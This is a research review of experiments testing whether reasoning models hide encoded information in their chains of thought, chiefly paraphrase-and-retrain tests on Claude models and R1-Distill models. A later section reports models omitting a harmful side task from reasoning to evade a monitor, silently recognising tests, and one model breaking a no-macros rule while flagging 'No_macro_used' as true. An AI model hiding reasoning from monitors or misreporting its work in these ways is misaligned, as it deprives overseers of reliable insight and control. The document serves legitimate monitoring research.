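A model might also do worse because it recognises that the text is not its own. Von Recum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, to distinguish reworded text from the model's own. The classifiers were up to 99.6% accurate, which the researchers take as a hint that models prefer their own style of reasoning. But the two kinds of text also look different to a human reader, so we should expect the activations to differ. The result does not show that this difference affects the model's answer.

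Models rarely report the difference when asked. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four larger open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. The researchers altered the first half of some traces, in one condition by paraphrasing it, and told the model that somebody might have changed its reasoning. The model then had to complete the trace and say whether it had noticed a change. Half the traces were unaltered, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and most results did not differ significantly from that. In early experiments without the warning, accuracy was consistently at chance.

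In another experiment, Napa and colleagues paraphrased one step of a finished trace, told the model they had done so and asked it which step had changed. On a set of difficult exam questions, each of the four models picked the right step less than 10% of the time. The models found an inserted irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time.

These experiments measured detection rather than accuracy and used different models, so they cannot directly explain the losses. They do make suspicion of tampering a less likely reason for a model to do worse after rewording. A model could still respond to the new style without being able to report it.

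### A lost code, a lost habit or lost content

Rewording would lower accuracy if it did any of three things. It might erase a code, which is information about the particular problem that the model had hidden in its phrasing. It might change a habit of style and so remove something more general, such as the model's tendency to stop and check. Or the paraphraser might leave out or alter a step that any careful reader would have needed.

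The average loss fell at each successive cut, which is evidence against a code. If the loss came from removing a code, it should have been larger towards the middle than at the earliest cut, where the model has few results to encode and 90% of the trace left in which to work them out again. A change of habit should produce the observed pattern, because an early change of style can affect nearly everything the model writes afterwards. The evidence is not conclusive, since a code might carry one choice made at the very beginning, and many other disturbances also do more harm early on.

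QwQ's result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that training for correct answers tends to produce a code. Its developers credit reinforcement learning for its abilities, so its training might have rewarded a code, yet rewording its reasoning barely affected its performance. The R1-Distill models' performance fell much more, although they had learned mainly by imitation. They could have copied a code from DeepSeek-R1, but they could just as well have copied its manner of reasoning without learning to reason well in any other.

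Von Recum and colleagues also had models continue each other's altered traces, all cut at 30%. R1-Distill-Llama 8B reached 94.0% majority robustness from its own openings and 93.8% from QwQ's. QwQ reached 99.3% from its own and 98.4% from R1-Distill-Llama's. If a model hid important results in wording that only it could read, it should do clearly worse when continuing another model's text. The differences are small, but each trace had already undergone one of the study's changes, so this is a weak test for such a code.

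It is easier to put a limit on how much content the paraphrases lost. The researchers compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand, and separately had GPT-5.1 judge whether the reasoning steps in 100 pairs from each subject were equivalent. It judged the steps equivalent in 98% of the science pairs, 93% of the mathematics pairs and 92% of the logic pairs. The researchers found that the rejected paraphrases had sometimes lost or altered subtle points.

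If every rejected paraphrase led to a wrong answer, lost content would account for about 2 of the 11.6 points lost on average in science at the earliest cut. It could account for 7 of the 9.5 points lost in mathematics and up to 8 points in logic, more than the 5.0 actually lost. Science had the most faithful paraphrases but the largest loss, which is the opposite of the pattern expected if lost content were the main cause. These limits depend on GPT-5.1 having recognised every omission that mattered.

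Small errors near the start of a trace can greatly reduce accuracy. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that R1-Distill-Qwen 7B's final accuracy averaged 40% lower when the first reasoning step was wrong. Models also follow the content of their traces. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the traces of three models, aimed at elements that normally appeared in over 99% of responses. DeepSeek-R1 then included the expected element in only about 26% or 44% of cases, depending on the type of hint, and two Qwen models did so in fewer than 15%.

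Yet the R1-Distill models recovered easily from the wrong steps that von Recum and colleagues inserted. This may be because the models were still writing in their usual style, which includes frequent checks. A paraphrase that introduces an error and also removes expressions of doubt makes the model less likely to catch the error, so losing content and losing the habit of checking can compound each other's effects.

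A change of habit fits the results best, at least for the R1-Distill models. Anthropic's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which involved training on reworded traces, also suggests that style alone can matter, since reformatting Claude's reasoning led to a 7-point loss. But the evidence from von Recum and colleagues is indirect. They didn't test a paraphrase in the model's usual hesitant voice, which would most clearly distinguish a habit from a code.

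Later paraphrase tests control for some of this. Liu and colleagues asked their paraphraser to keep the exact meaning and roughly the same number of words, so that a shorter text alone would not cause a loss. But a paraphrase of equal length could still change the tone, for example by turning every question into a statement.

### Whether a readable "wait" is encoded reasoning

"Wait" can change what a model does next, and a paraphraser can remove it, as it can a surface code. But the word's effect comes from its ordinary meaning. A person who reads "Wait, is that correct?" understands that the writer is about to check something, and the model does then check it.

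Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, quote an argument from a Google DeepMind paper that supports this reading. The argument is that people can understand written reasoning because language models first learn to predict human text, which should lead them to use words with their ordinary meanings. A model uses "wait" in its ordinary sense when the word introduces a check, but would not be doing so if it had come to use "wait" for an even number and "hmm" for an odd one.

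Opening a trace with "Okay, so" is a harder case because it may put the model into an informal style in which checks are more common, even though the words' ordinary meaning has nothing to do with checking. On a broad definition, the style therefore carries hidden information. But this information is only a general tendency that would be the same for any problem. It doesn't include whether a number is odd or which branch of a proof to take, so it can't conceal a step of the reasoning from someone reading the trace.

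This difference suggests an experiment in which researchers replace each expression of doubt with a randomly chosen synonym, such as "hold on" for "wait". The replacement would remove any code that depended on the choice of expression but preserve the habit of checking. If accuracy held up after that change but fell when the same expressions were deleted, the model would have been relying on something its readers could see.

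## Training a model on paraphrased reasoning: the 2025 test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Rewording a trace while a model is still writing it disrupts the model as well as any hidden code it might be using, so a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. Fabien Roger, who had proposed paraphrasing as a safeguard with Greenblatt in 2023, ran into this problem when he tested an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (March 2025) describes how he avoided it by rewording finished traces, training a fresh copy of the base model to reason in the reworded style, and checking whether that copy solved fewer problems.

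### Seven points lost before any rewording

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "hybrid reasoning model", meaning that it can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. The obvious test would pause the model after every paragraph of reasoning, reword the paragraph and let the model continue. But mathematical reasoning contains many one-line equations, which leave little to reword, so Roger wanted larger pieces with clear boundaries.

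In an exploratory experiment, he asked the model to divide its thoughts into blocks, with a tag before and after each. Even without any paraphrasing, this request lowered pass@1 by 7 points on MATH, a standard set of competition mathematics problems.

A loss of that size could easily be mistaken for evidence of a code. Suppose a model scores 90% when it reasons normally, 83% when it has to use tags, and 80% when it uses tags and a paraphraser rewords each block. Someone who compared only the first and last scores would attribute all ten points to the rewording, when it caused at most three. Even those three might be lost because the reworded text is strange to the model.

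Roger later suggested two ways to make the test fairer. The first is to train a copy of the model on its own traces, cut into tagged blocks but otherwise unchanged, and then reword the blocks during use. The copy would be familiar with the tags but not with the paraphrased text. The second is to include some reworded blocks in the training traces, so that the copy is familiar with those too. But the copy may then learn a reworded version of the code, which the test would miss. Training on paraphrases has the same weakness but avoids the interruptions.

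### From 10,000 traces to two trained copies

Roger started with 10,000 correct mathematics traces from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Correct traces suit the test because, if the model used a code to help it reach right answers, they should contain that code.

The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased the traces, receiving each one in full. When a paraphrase ran past the limit on a single reply, Roger gave the unfinished text back as the start of the next reply, and the model continued from there.

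A code hidden in the wording would still be usable if the paraphraser consistently swapped one style for another, so Roger tried both to standardise the wording and to randomise it. He gave the paraphraser rules that push different phrasings towards the same form, and he ran it at temperature 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it picks tokens in proportion to the probabilities it gives them, so the same passage can be paraphrased differently each time.

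The instructions also called for very common formatting, such as plain English and LaTeX (the usual notation for typing mathematics), because the base model might have trouble imitating an unusual style.

Roger then removed both the original and its paraphrase if the paraphrase was more than 25% shorter or longer, which excluded roughly one pair in ten. A much shorter paraphrase would probably have lost steps, and it would also have taught the copy to write less and so use fewer forward passes. Removing both texts kept the two training sets on the same problems. The filter could not detect a paraphrase that dropped one step and lengthened another to compensate.

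Finally, he fine-tuned one copy of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. He trained both to produce the reasoning and the final answer. He then tested them on MATH problems, with each copy generating all of its own reasoning, again at temperature 1. Pass@1 came from a sample of 1,500, graded by a program that accepted only exact matches with the reference answer.

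### One trace before and after

Roger published the openings of two traces next to their paraphrases. One problem is to find the cosecant of 330°, which is 1 divided by the sine of 330°. The sine is −1/2, so the answer is −2. In the original trace, the model reaches −2 in a few lines, checks it twice, and then starts again.

| Point in the trace | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the definition | "I'll use the fact that" | "Let's utilize the relationship" |
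| Recalling that sin 30° is 1/2 | "I know that" | "Recalling a trigonometric value", which is now "about" 1/2 |
| Computing −2 | "Now I can compute" | "Doing computation" |
| First check | "Actually, let me double-check this." | "Let's verify this result." |
| Second check | "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." | "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation." |
| Starting again | "Actually, hang on", then a restart because "I think I made an error" | "This is wrong. Let's try something different", then a restart because "there might be an error" |

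The paraphrase hardly changed the mathematics. Both versions rewrite 330° as 360° − 30°, find the sine, invert it, confirm the sign from the quadrant and invert the fraction again, in the same order. Paraphrasing would therefore have preserved a code carried by the meaning of the text. For example, if the model had used the number of checks to store a bit, the paraphrase would contain the same bit.

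The wording changed a good deal. "I" became "let's", and short labels such as "Doing substitution" appeared above the equations. The paraphraser also wrongly used "about" for the sine of 30°, which is exactly 1/2, though this does no harm here. More seriously, it twice put "This is wrong" after a correct result. The original only expressed doubt about −2, but the paraphrase rejects it outright.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's paraphrases kept the model's second thoughts and exaggerated them. In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, by contrast, the paraphraser removed many of the expressions of doubt, and the models continued in a more confident voice. If several of the R1-Distill models lost accuracy because they stopped checking their work, a copy of Claude trained on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's paraphrases was less likely to lose accuracy for that reason.

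The paraphraser seems to use "This is wrong" as a stock phrase. The other published problem gives three corners of a rectangle as complex numbers and asks for the fourth. Where the model wrote in the original trace that it was making the problem too complicated, the paraphrase again has "This is wrong. Let's try something different." Another paraphrase of the same trace includes "This doesn't help with X", although the problem has no X. The paraphraser probably copied this placeholder from its instructions, which would mean that the standardising rules supplied a few fixed sentences for giving up on an approach.

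Fixed sentences are useful in this test because they replace many ways of expressing doubt with one. But the cosecant paraphrase only partly standardises the wording. The original has "let me double-check this" at the first check and "hang on" at the next two points, and the paraphrase keeps that distinction by using one sentence at the first check and another at the next two. If the model had stored a bit of information in that choice, a new copy could learn the replacement pair as easily as the original pair.

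Paraphrasing did remove some features that could have hidden information. The original rectangle trace spreads each subtraction over several aligned lines, while the paraphrase puts it on one line. The paraphraser also corrected the original's misspelling of "possibilities". A surface code might use such features because few readers would look for information in a line break or a typing error.

The copy trained on paraphrases learned more than their vocabulary. Given the cosecant problem, it used a different method, converting the angle to radians and correctly finding a sine of −1/2 and a cosine of √3/2. It then wrote "This is wrong. Let's try something different." A little later it rejected the cosine again, this time on the mistaken basis that cosines are negative in the fourth quadrant.

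A person who took the phrase literally when reading these traces would be misled, because it often follows a correct step. In the copy's reasoning, it seems closer in meaning to "check again". This is a minor effect in a few published samples, but the method was meant to remove private uses of language, and here the paraphraser replaced words that had their ordinary meaning with a sentence that did not.

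### How close the two copies came

Anthropic describes the accuracy of the two copies as "very close" and concludes that encoded reasoning plays no significant role on MATH. It charts the results without giving exact accuracies in the text, but Roger gave approximate figures in his replies to readers. He multiplied the gap between the copies by five to get a cautious upper limit of about 7 points, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points. He put the difference between reasoning and not reasoning at more than 50 points.

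Roger estimated that each accuracy had a standard error (the typical error from testing on a limited sample) of about 1 point. If the two measurements were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 1.4 points, the same size as the gap between them. The uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller because both copies answered the same questions, but it may be larger because the estimate ignores how much the results would vary if Roger trained each copy again from the start. The results are therefore compatible with no loss or a loss of a few points.

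This test is more informative than the 2023 one because the benefit from reasoning was much larger. It was more than 50 points, whereas in 2023 it was at most 15 points on any task and under 5 on most. If a surface code had supplied even a fifth of the benefit in the 2025 test and the paraphraser had removed it, the second copy's accuracy would have been at least 10 points lower, a difference many times the standard error.

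A surface code could still have contributed to the result indirectly. The model might have relied on a code during part of its reinforcement learning to discover good ways to solve problems, then written those methods out in its traces. A paraphraser would preserve the methods, so the second copy would benefit from a code it had never seen. Roger accepts that this is possible but says it would be surprising, because the code would have to be useful for learning and yet unnecessary for a copy that solves problems just as well afterwards.

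### Weaker models, damaged traces and no traces

Roger also varied the training text, and besides the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet he used four weaker ones, which he labels XL, L, M and S.

| What the copy learned to write before its answer | Base models | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Traces paraphrased whole | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Very close to training on the originals |
| Traces paraphrased whole | XL, L, M, S | Much lower overall, but not very different from training on the originals |
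| Traces paraphrased in chunks | Several | Slightly lower than training on the originals |
| Traces with 5% of words missing | L | Slightly lower than with complete traces |
| Traces with 20% of words missing | L | Much lower than with complete traces |
| Nothing | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, L | Poor |
| The numbers from 1 to 3,000 | L | Poor, and no better than writing nothing |

The results from the weaker base models help to show that the paraphrases were good training material. If rewording had made the reasoning harder to imitate, these models should have struggled with it most, and they did not. Their results provide less evidence about whether the original traces contained a code, because a weak model may fail to learn a subtle code from some 10,000 examples. Its two copies would then score alike even if the code existed.

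The chunked paraphrases came closest to a positive result in the study. Roger cut each trace into several pieces and used a slightly different prompt, which made the paraphrases less consistent in style. In the cosecant example, the second check becomes "Let's double-check this computation", and "This is wrong" appears only at the restart. The original used "hang on" in both places, so the same words were paraphrased differently, which would make any code in them harder for a copy to recover.

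Accuracy was slightly worse after training on these versions. Anthropic still describes the results as worse "especially for small models", but Roger told a reader that this was based on earlier results and that he would correct it. The comparison is inexact because he did not apply the length filter to the chunked paraphrases, and he says a matched comparison would make them look slightly worse still. The difference is small compared with the standard error for a single model, but Roger thought it was probably real because it appeared in several models tested on the same questions.

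This result has two plausible explanations. The chunked paraphrases may have erased more of a small surface code than the whole-trace paraphrases did, or their uneven style and occasional nonsense, like the stray "X", may have made them worse examples to learn from. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the inconsistency that makes a code harder to preserve also makes the text harder to imitate. A useful control would make the style of the original traces equally uneven without changing the features that might carry a code, but it is hard to know which features those are.

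Dropping words at random is a cruder way to disrupt a hidden code. It should work well against a code that fails when a small part of the text is missing. For example, a model might store a bit in whether a paragraph has an odd or even number of words. With one word in twenty gone, a 60-word paragraph would lose about three, and its word count would no longer reliably indicate the bit.

Random gaps also damage the meaning. If the word "negative" disappears from a sentence about the sign of the sine, even a careful reader may be misled. The copy also learns to leave out words, so its own reasoning on new problems has similar gaps. Roger calls the fall in accuracy ambiguous for this reason and takes it mainly as a sign that base models have trouble imitating badly damaged reasoning.

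Roger dropped words from the original traces and from the paraphrases, and found no significant difference in how much performance fell. If the originals had contained a useful but fragile code that the paraphrases lacked, dropping words should have hurt the model trained on the originals more. But he ran this experiment only on base model L, which performed far below the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model and may not have learned such a code.

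The empty-trace and counting conditions test whether the copies needed their reasoning at all. Without this check, equal scores for originals and paraphrases could mean that the copies answered from the question alone, as GPT-2 seems to have done in the tests by Parcalabescu and Frank. A copy trained to write nothing before its answer performed poorly, so not all the problems could be solved without reasoning. For the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model, Roger graded the empty-trace answers slightly more leniently than the rest. Strict grading would have lowered the empty-trace score a little and made the measured benefit of reasoning a little larger.

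Even so, the reasoning might help only by giving the model more forward passes, a benefit that a paraphrase would preserve. To test this, Roger trained a copy of the model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, which gave it thousands of extra forward passes but no information about the problem. Accuracy was no better than with no reasoning trace, so the benefit must have come from the reasoning's meaning or wording. The paraphrase results suggest that most of it came from the meaning.

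The counting result may not hold for every model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later found that filler tokens help more recent models on mathematics problems they must answer without written reasoning. For such a model, an experimenter would have to measure the gain from filler and subtract it from the benefit of reasoning before asking how much of the remainder a code could explain.

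### The conditions of the test

Roger's conclusion applies only to one early checkpoint. Reinforcement learning continued after that point, and a code could have developed later.

He chose mathematics because a paraphrase test needs tasks where written reasoning greatly improves a model's answers, and mathematics is the main area where it does. He also argued that if reinforcement learning produces codes, mathematics and programming are among the most likely places to find them, because developers do a great deal of that training there. The choice leaves out tasks where training penalises the content of the reasoning. A model could gain by hiding a step in those tasks, but it rarely has a reason to in mathematics.

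Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same company, wrote all the main paraphrases. One reader worried that it might have learned the same code as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and preserved it. Roger said he would be very surprised if it could recognise and keep such a code, but agreed that other paraphrasers would be worth trying. He had tried the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and found it very hard to get it to reword long texts. In 2023, he and Greenblatt had advised using a paraphraser too weak to understand a code. That advice is harder to follow in practice because the paraphraser also needs some ability to rewrite pages of mathematics faithfully.

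Developers can control how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasons, and Roger used a relatively high limit for every trace. Pressure to be brief is one of the main reasons to expect a model to reason in a code. Roger thought his results mostly ruled out the view that even mild control of length would produce a lot of hidden reasoning because English is so much less efficient than a code. He did not test traces written under a tight limit, where the pressure to be brief would be strongest.

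## The same training test on newer Claude models

Roger tested an early checkpoint of a single model, so the result left open whether a code would appear in stronger models or after longer training. Anthropic has since repeated the test on three newer models and reported the results in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the card for Claude Opus 4.6, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Rewording the training traces made little difference to accuracy in any of these tests.

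### Three repeats

Anthropic followed Roger's procedure each time. It took the traces from the model's reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and used only those without tool use (such as running code). Each of the two trained copies attempted every test question 16 times.

The cards show the accuracies in charts, with 95% confidence intervals, and the text describes them only as "very similar". *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives chart readings of about 0.864 and 0.866 for the two copies, without specifying which is which, and 0.163 for accuracy with empty traces. The card's text contains no numbers to confirm these readings.

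| Model | Date of card | Traces | Paraphraser | Benchmark | Accuracy with original and paraphrased traces | Accuracy with empty traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIME 2025 | Very similar | No figure in the text |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4, new instructions | AIME 2025 | Very similar | No figure in the text |
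| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4, same instructions as for Opus 4.6 | Internal mathematics benchmark | Very similar, about 86.4% and 86.6% | About 16.3% |

Anthropic titles the section "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking" in all three cards, but concludes only that people could probably understand most of the information the model uses from its reasoning on mathematics tasks. It called this "very likely" for Opus 4.5 but only "likely" for the later two models, although the later tests used a better paraphraser.

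### A paraphraser that copies less

For the Opus 4.6 test, Anthropic replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphraser that Roger had used with Claude Sonnet 4 and updated its instructions. The new paraphraser repeats large chunks of the original text less often. The earlier one must therefore have copied some long passages, along with any code they contained.

This weakens the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and probably the one for Opus 4.5, which also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the paraphraser. Suppose a model hides information in its list style, and the paraphraser repeats the relevant passages word for word in a quarter of 11,000 traces. The copy of the model trained on paraphrases would still get 2,750 examples containing the code, which might be enough to learn it. Anthropic does not report how much text either paraphraser repeated. This objection applies less to the results for Opus 4.6 and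 Mythos Preview, which had the same outcome.

The gap in ability between the paraphraser and the tested model has also grown. Claude Sonnet 4 is much weaker than Mythos Preview, so it is less likely to recognise and preserve a subtle code. This larger gap is closer to what Roger and Greenblatt recommended in 2023. A weaker paraphraser might also garble difficult mathematics, but training on garbled traces would have lowered accuracy, which hardly changed.

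### The copy and the model it imitates

In all three tests, Anthropic removed the written solution that normally follows the reasoning and kept only the boxed final answer. If the solutions had stayed in the training data, both copies could have learned to work through the problem a second time there, in text that nobody had paraphrased, and this might have made up for whatever the paraphrase had erased.

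For Opus 4.5, Anthropic also compared the copy trained on original traces with the checkpoint that had undergone reinforcement learning. The copy did slightly worse, and Anthropic suggests the missing solutions could explain the drop.

The comparison helps address one of Anwar and colleagues' objections, that the copy trained on original traces might never learn to use a code. If a code had added 20 points to the original model's score and the copy had failed to learn it, the copy should have scored about 20 points lower, unless it made up the loss in some other way. So if the drop is small, any code either contributes little on these problems or was learned by the copy. If the copy learned a surface code, paraphrasing should have erased that code and lowered the score of the copy trained on paraphrased traces.

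### What thirty questions can show

The two Opus tests used AIME 2025, a competition for strong American high-school students. Its problems are harder than most of those in MATH, the benchmark Roger used, so they should require more reasoning. But there are only 30 of them, compared with 1,500 in Roger's sample from MATH.

Each copy attempted 30 questions 16 times each, for a total of 480 attempts. If a copy were right 90% of the time and the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2.7 points either side of its score. But attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so the result depends heavily on a few questions. If a copy went from always solving one question to never solving it, its score would fall by 3.3 points. The test could detect a code that supplied a large part of the benefit of reasoning, but it could easily miss one that added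 only two or three points.

A more serious problem is that the base model may have seen the questions and their answers. The competition took place in February 2025, and Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 partly on internet text from as late as May 2025. Anthropic tries to remove test material from its training data, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledges that results on material available online may be contaminated. A copy that has memorized an answer will get the question right after an original trace, a paraphrased one or an empty one. The accuracy of a copy trained to write no reasoning would therefore show how much memorization could explain, but the text of the two Opus cards doesn't give that figure.

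### A benefit of about 70 points

The Mythos Preview test largely avoids this difficulty. An internal benchmark is less likely to have appeared online, and if the outside summary of the chart is accurate, the model scored only about 16% with empty traces, so it could not have answered most of the questions from memory or by quick calculation. Reasoning added about 70 points, compared with a little over 50 in Roger's test and at most 15 in 2023.

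If a surface code had supplied a tenth of that benefit and paraphrasing had erased it, the second copy would have scored about 7 points lower than the first. The actual gap was about 0.2 points. The smallest code the test could have detected depends on the width of the confidence intervals, which depends partly on the number of questions. Anthropic does not state that number in its description of the test. Even a true difference of 3 points would be only about 4% of the benefit.

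Some of the 70 points may come from the extra forward passes that a trace provides. In a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that the model, like other recent Claude models, gains a limited amount from filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning. Anthropic thinks the model can use the filler to run many small computations in parallel, but not to do computations in which each step builds on the last. Roger found no gain in his counting test, but he ran it on a weaker base model.

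The descriptions of the three newer tests don't include a counting condition. This probably matters little for Mythos Preview. Even if filler alone had raised accuracy from 16% to 26%, the trace's content would still have added about 60 points. A code that supplied a tenth of those points would have been worth 6 points instead of 7.

### Later in training, but not at the end

Anthropic used traces from an earlier checkpoint in every repeat because the test is expensive. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it chose a checkpoint from after most of the reinforcement learning, which is an improvement on the early checkpoint used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

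Anthropic expects the final models to give similar results because it thinks any encoded reasoning would emerge gradually. This is plausible, since a model has to learn both to write a hidden signal and to use it later, and neither skill helps much without the other. But for the same reason, encoded reasoning could develop quickly once a model had begun to do both. Anthropic gives no measurements to support its expectation of gradual emergence. Running the test once on a final model would remove the need for this assumption.

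Agreement between the tests is also weaker evidence because the models are related. Opus 4.6 first learned to reason by imitating earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 used no code, Opus 4.6 had none to copy, and any code would have had to develop during its own reinforcement learning. The second result therefore mostly adds evidence about that reinforcement learning.

### What the models leave out of their reasoning

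In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic warns that although the model probably doesn't use encoded reasoning, it may not always write down what a monitor would need to know. The same cards contain evidence supporting this.

One example is SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a long task and a harmful side task without making a second, monitoring model suspicious. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. The two models differed this much even though both had shown little or no dependence on a surface code in mathematics.

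Mythos Preview went further in this direction. With a large reasoning budget, its traces stayed on the main task and did not explicitly name the side task. It completed the side task undetected only about 4% to 5% of the time, but this was the highest rate of any model Anthropic had tested with that monitor and visible reasoning.

Omissions also occur when nobody has asked the model to hide anything. *Section 4b* reports that in 6.5% of turns in simulated audits, methods for interpreting activations found signs that Mythos Preview recognised it was being tested, although its text did not mention this. In another case, the model was required to avoid macros but used them anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Its activations suggested that it was taking the grader into account, but its reasoning showed no sign of this.

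A model can leave something out without using a code, but the paraphrase test cannot show that this happened in SHADE-Arena, because Anthropic ran the test only on mathematics. If Mythos Preview had planned part of a side task in innocent-looking remarks about the main task, the test would have missed it. Training a copy on reworded SHADE-Arena traces could help to check for this, but success at the side task is so rare that a drop in the success rate would be hard to measure.

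### Other Claude models

Some Claude cards list no section on encoded content in their tables of contents, including the Sonnet 4.6 card (February 2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 (July), and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September). A brief mention could still appear elsewhere in these long documents, but the three cards that report the test each give it its own section.

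Anthropic says it evaluated Sonnet 4.6 in less detail because the model did not advance the state of the art. It describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which came out a month earlier. That reasoning would not explain why Anthropic left the test out for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of what it calls its most capable model.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, also share one underlying model. Anthropic (2026) describes Mythos 5's reasoning as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon, which is one more reason to repeat the training test on these later models. The summary of that card does not mention a paraphrase test, but the card may still include one, since the Mythos Preview card contains a paraphrase test that its abstract does not mention.

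Text can be dense without being encoded. A specialist may follow jargon that other readers cannot, and a paraphrase in plainer words could preserve everything in it. Still, in the three cards that report the test, Anthropic also relied on the traces reading like ordinary language, and Mythos 5's traces read less like it. The test would also be harder to run. A paraphraser that misunderstood compressed reasoning would damage its content, and accuracy might fall even though the model had used no code. Anthropic would need to check the paraphrases for lost steps, as von Recum and colleagues did, before interpreting such a fall.

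The other observation, from the September card, is that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Those tests measure how well a model can control its reasoning, whereas the paraphrase test measures whether it normally depends on a code. A model could be good at keeping a topic out of its reasoning and still solve mathematics problems in plain language.

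### One developer and one kind of task

In its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the mathematics result is evidence about other tasks too. It reasons that mathematics should be among the heavily trained kinds of task that gain most from hidden step-by-step reasoning, so if no code appeared there, one is less likely to have appeared elsewhere.

Roger made a similar argument for testing on mathematics, but neither argument applies to codes that a model might develop to hide reasoning that training penalises. The traces also exclude tool use, although these models do much of their work by running code, searching and editing files. A model can store results in those files or in code comments, which rewording its reasoning would not change.

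The same report overstates what the experiment showed. It says that Opus 4.6 solves mathematics problems no worse when a paraphrase replaces its thinking text. That would be a rewrite-and-continue test, but the system card describes a train-on-paraphrase test. Rewording the model's own thinking might have given a different result, as it did for several models that von Recum and colleagues studied, if only because of the change in style.

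Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own models, with its own models as paraphrasers. Outside organisations also test Claude before release, as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did with Opus 5. But training on paraphrases requires the base model and thousands of unedited traces, which ordinary access to a finished Claude model does not provide. Anthropic could more easily switch to another company's paraphraser, which would address the worry that Claude models share habits of wording.

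Researchers elsewhere could run the whole experiment on an open model. The R1-Distill models already cover half of it, since they are smaller models fine-tuned on original traces from DeepSeek-R1. For the full comparison, researchers could generate new traces from DeepSeek-R1, reword them while keeping the expressions of doubt, and train two copies of the same starting model, one on the original traces and one on the reworded ones. If the copies scored alike, a surface code would be a less likely explanation for why several R1-Distill models lost accuracy when their reasoning was reworded. The comparison would be more convincing with the large public base model from which DeepSeek built R1, because a small model might fail to learn a subtle code.

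## From unchanged accuracy to no encoded reasoning: the argument step by step

In all four of Anthropic's training tests, the copy trained on reworded traces scored about as well as the copy trained on the originals. To conclude that the original model used no encoded reasoning, we need four further premises:

1. The paraphraser erased any code in the traces, or at least a substantial part of it.
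2. If there was a code, the copy trained on the original traces learned to use it.
3. Training on reworded traces brought no separate benefit that made up for the loss of a code.
4. What holds for the tested mathematics problems also holds for other tasks, and for codes that a model uses only rarely.

### How much of a code a paraphraser removes

In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt measured how much hidden information survives rewording. They built codes from ordinary programs that could call language models, so the codes were probably stronger than any a model of the time would have invented. Each code hid a message of random bits in an answer, which GPT-4 wrote in most experiments. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, then reworded the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the message.

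Rewording almost always left fewer than 2 bits of encoded information per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. The answers kept nearly all of their quality on algebra questions, but quality fell by 8% on general instructions.

These figures are averages, so they can hide occasional large leaks. Roger and Greenblatt counted how often the decoder recovered a whole message and treated every other message as lost. By their formula, a 30-bit message that survived in one of 15 answers would count as only about 1.6 bits per answer. Small leaks can matter too, since the list-marker example needs just one bit. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 10-kilobyte trace could still carry 30 bits.

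They concluded that rewording would make encoded reasoning mostly useless, provided that the paraphraser sees the question and keeps only what is relevant to it, and that an evaluator penalises abnormal-looking text. Their figures come from short answers and 2023 models, so they are only a rough guide to what happens when a newer model rewords pages of mathematics.

Liu and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing reveals a code that is known to be in a model's reasoning. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B Think, an open reasoning model, on 5,000 encoded traces for each of three tasks, and fine-tuned comparison models on plain traces. They chose tasks where getting the right answer clearly depended on reasoning. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, solved at most 18% of the problems without a trace and more than 92% with one.

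Their paraphrase score separated the encoding models from the comparison models on all three tasks. They measured the separation with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The separation was clearest early in training and tended to fade later, especially on the task of finding the largest island in a grid. The researchers suggest that some of the less clear results may have arisen because it was hard to train a model to both encode its reasoning and stay accurate.

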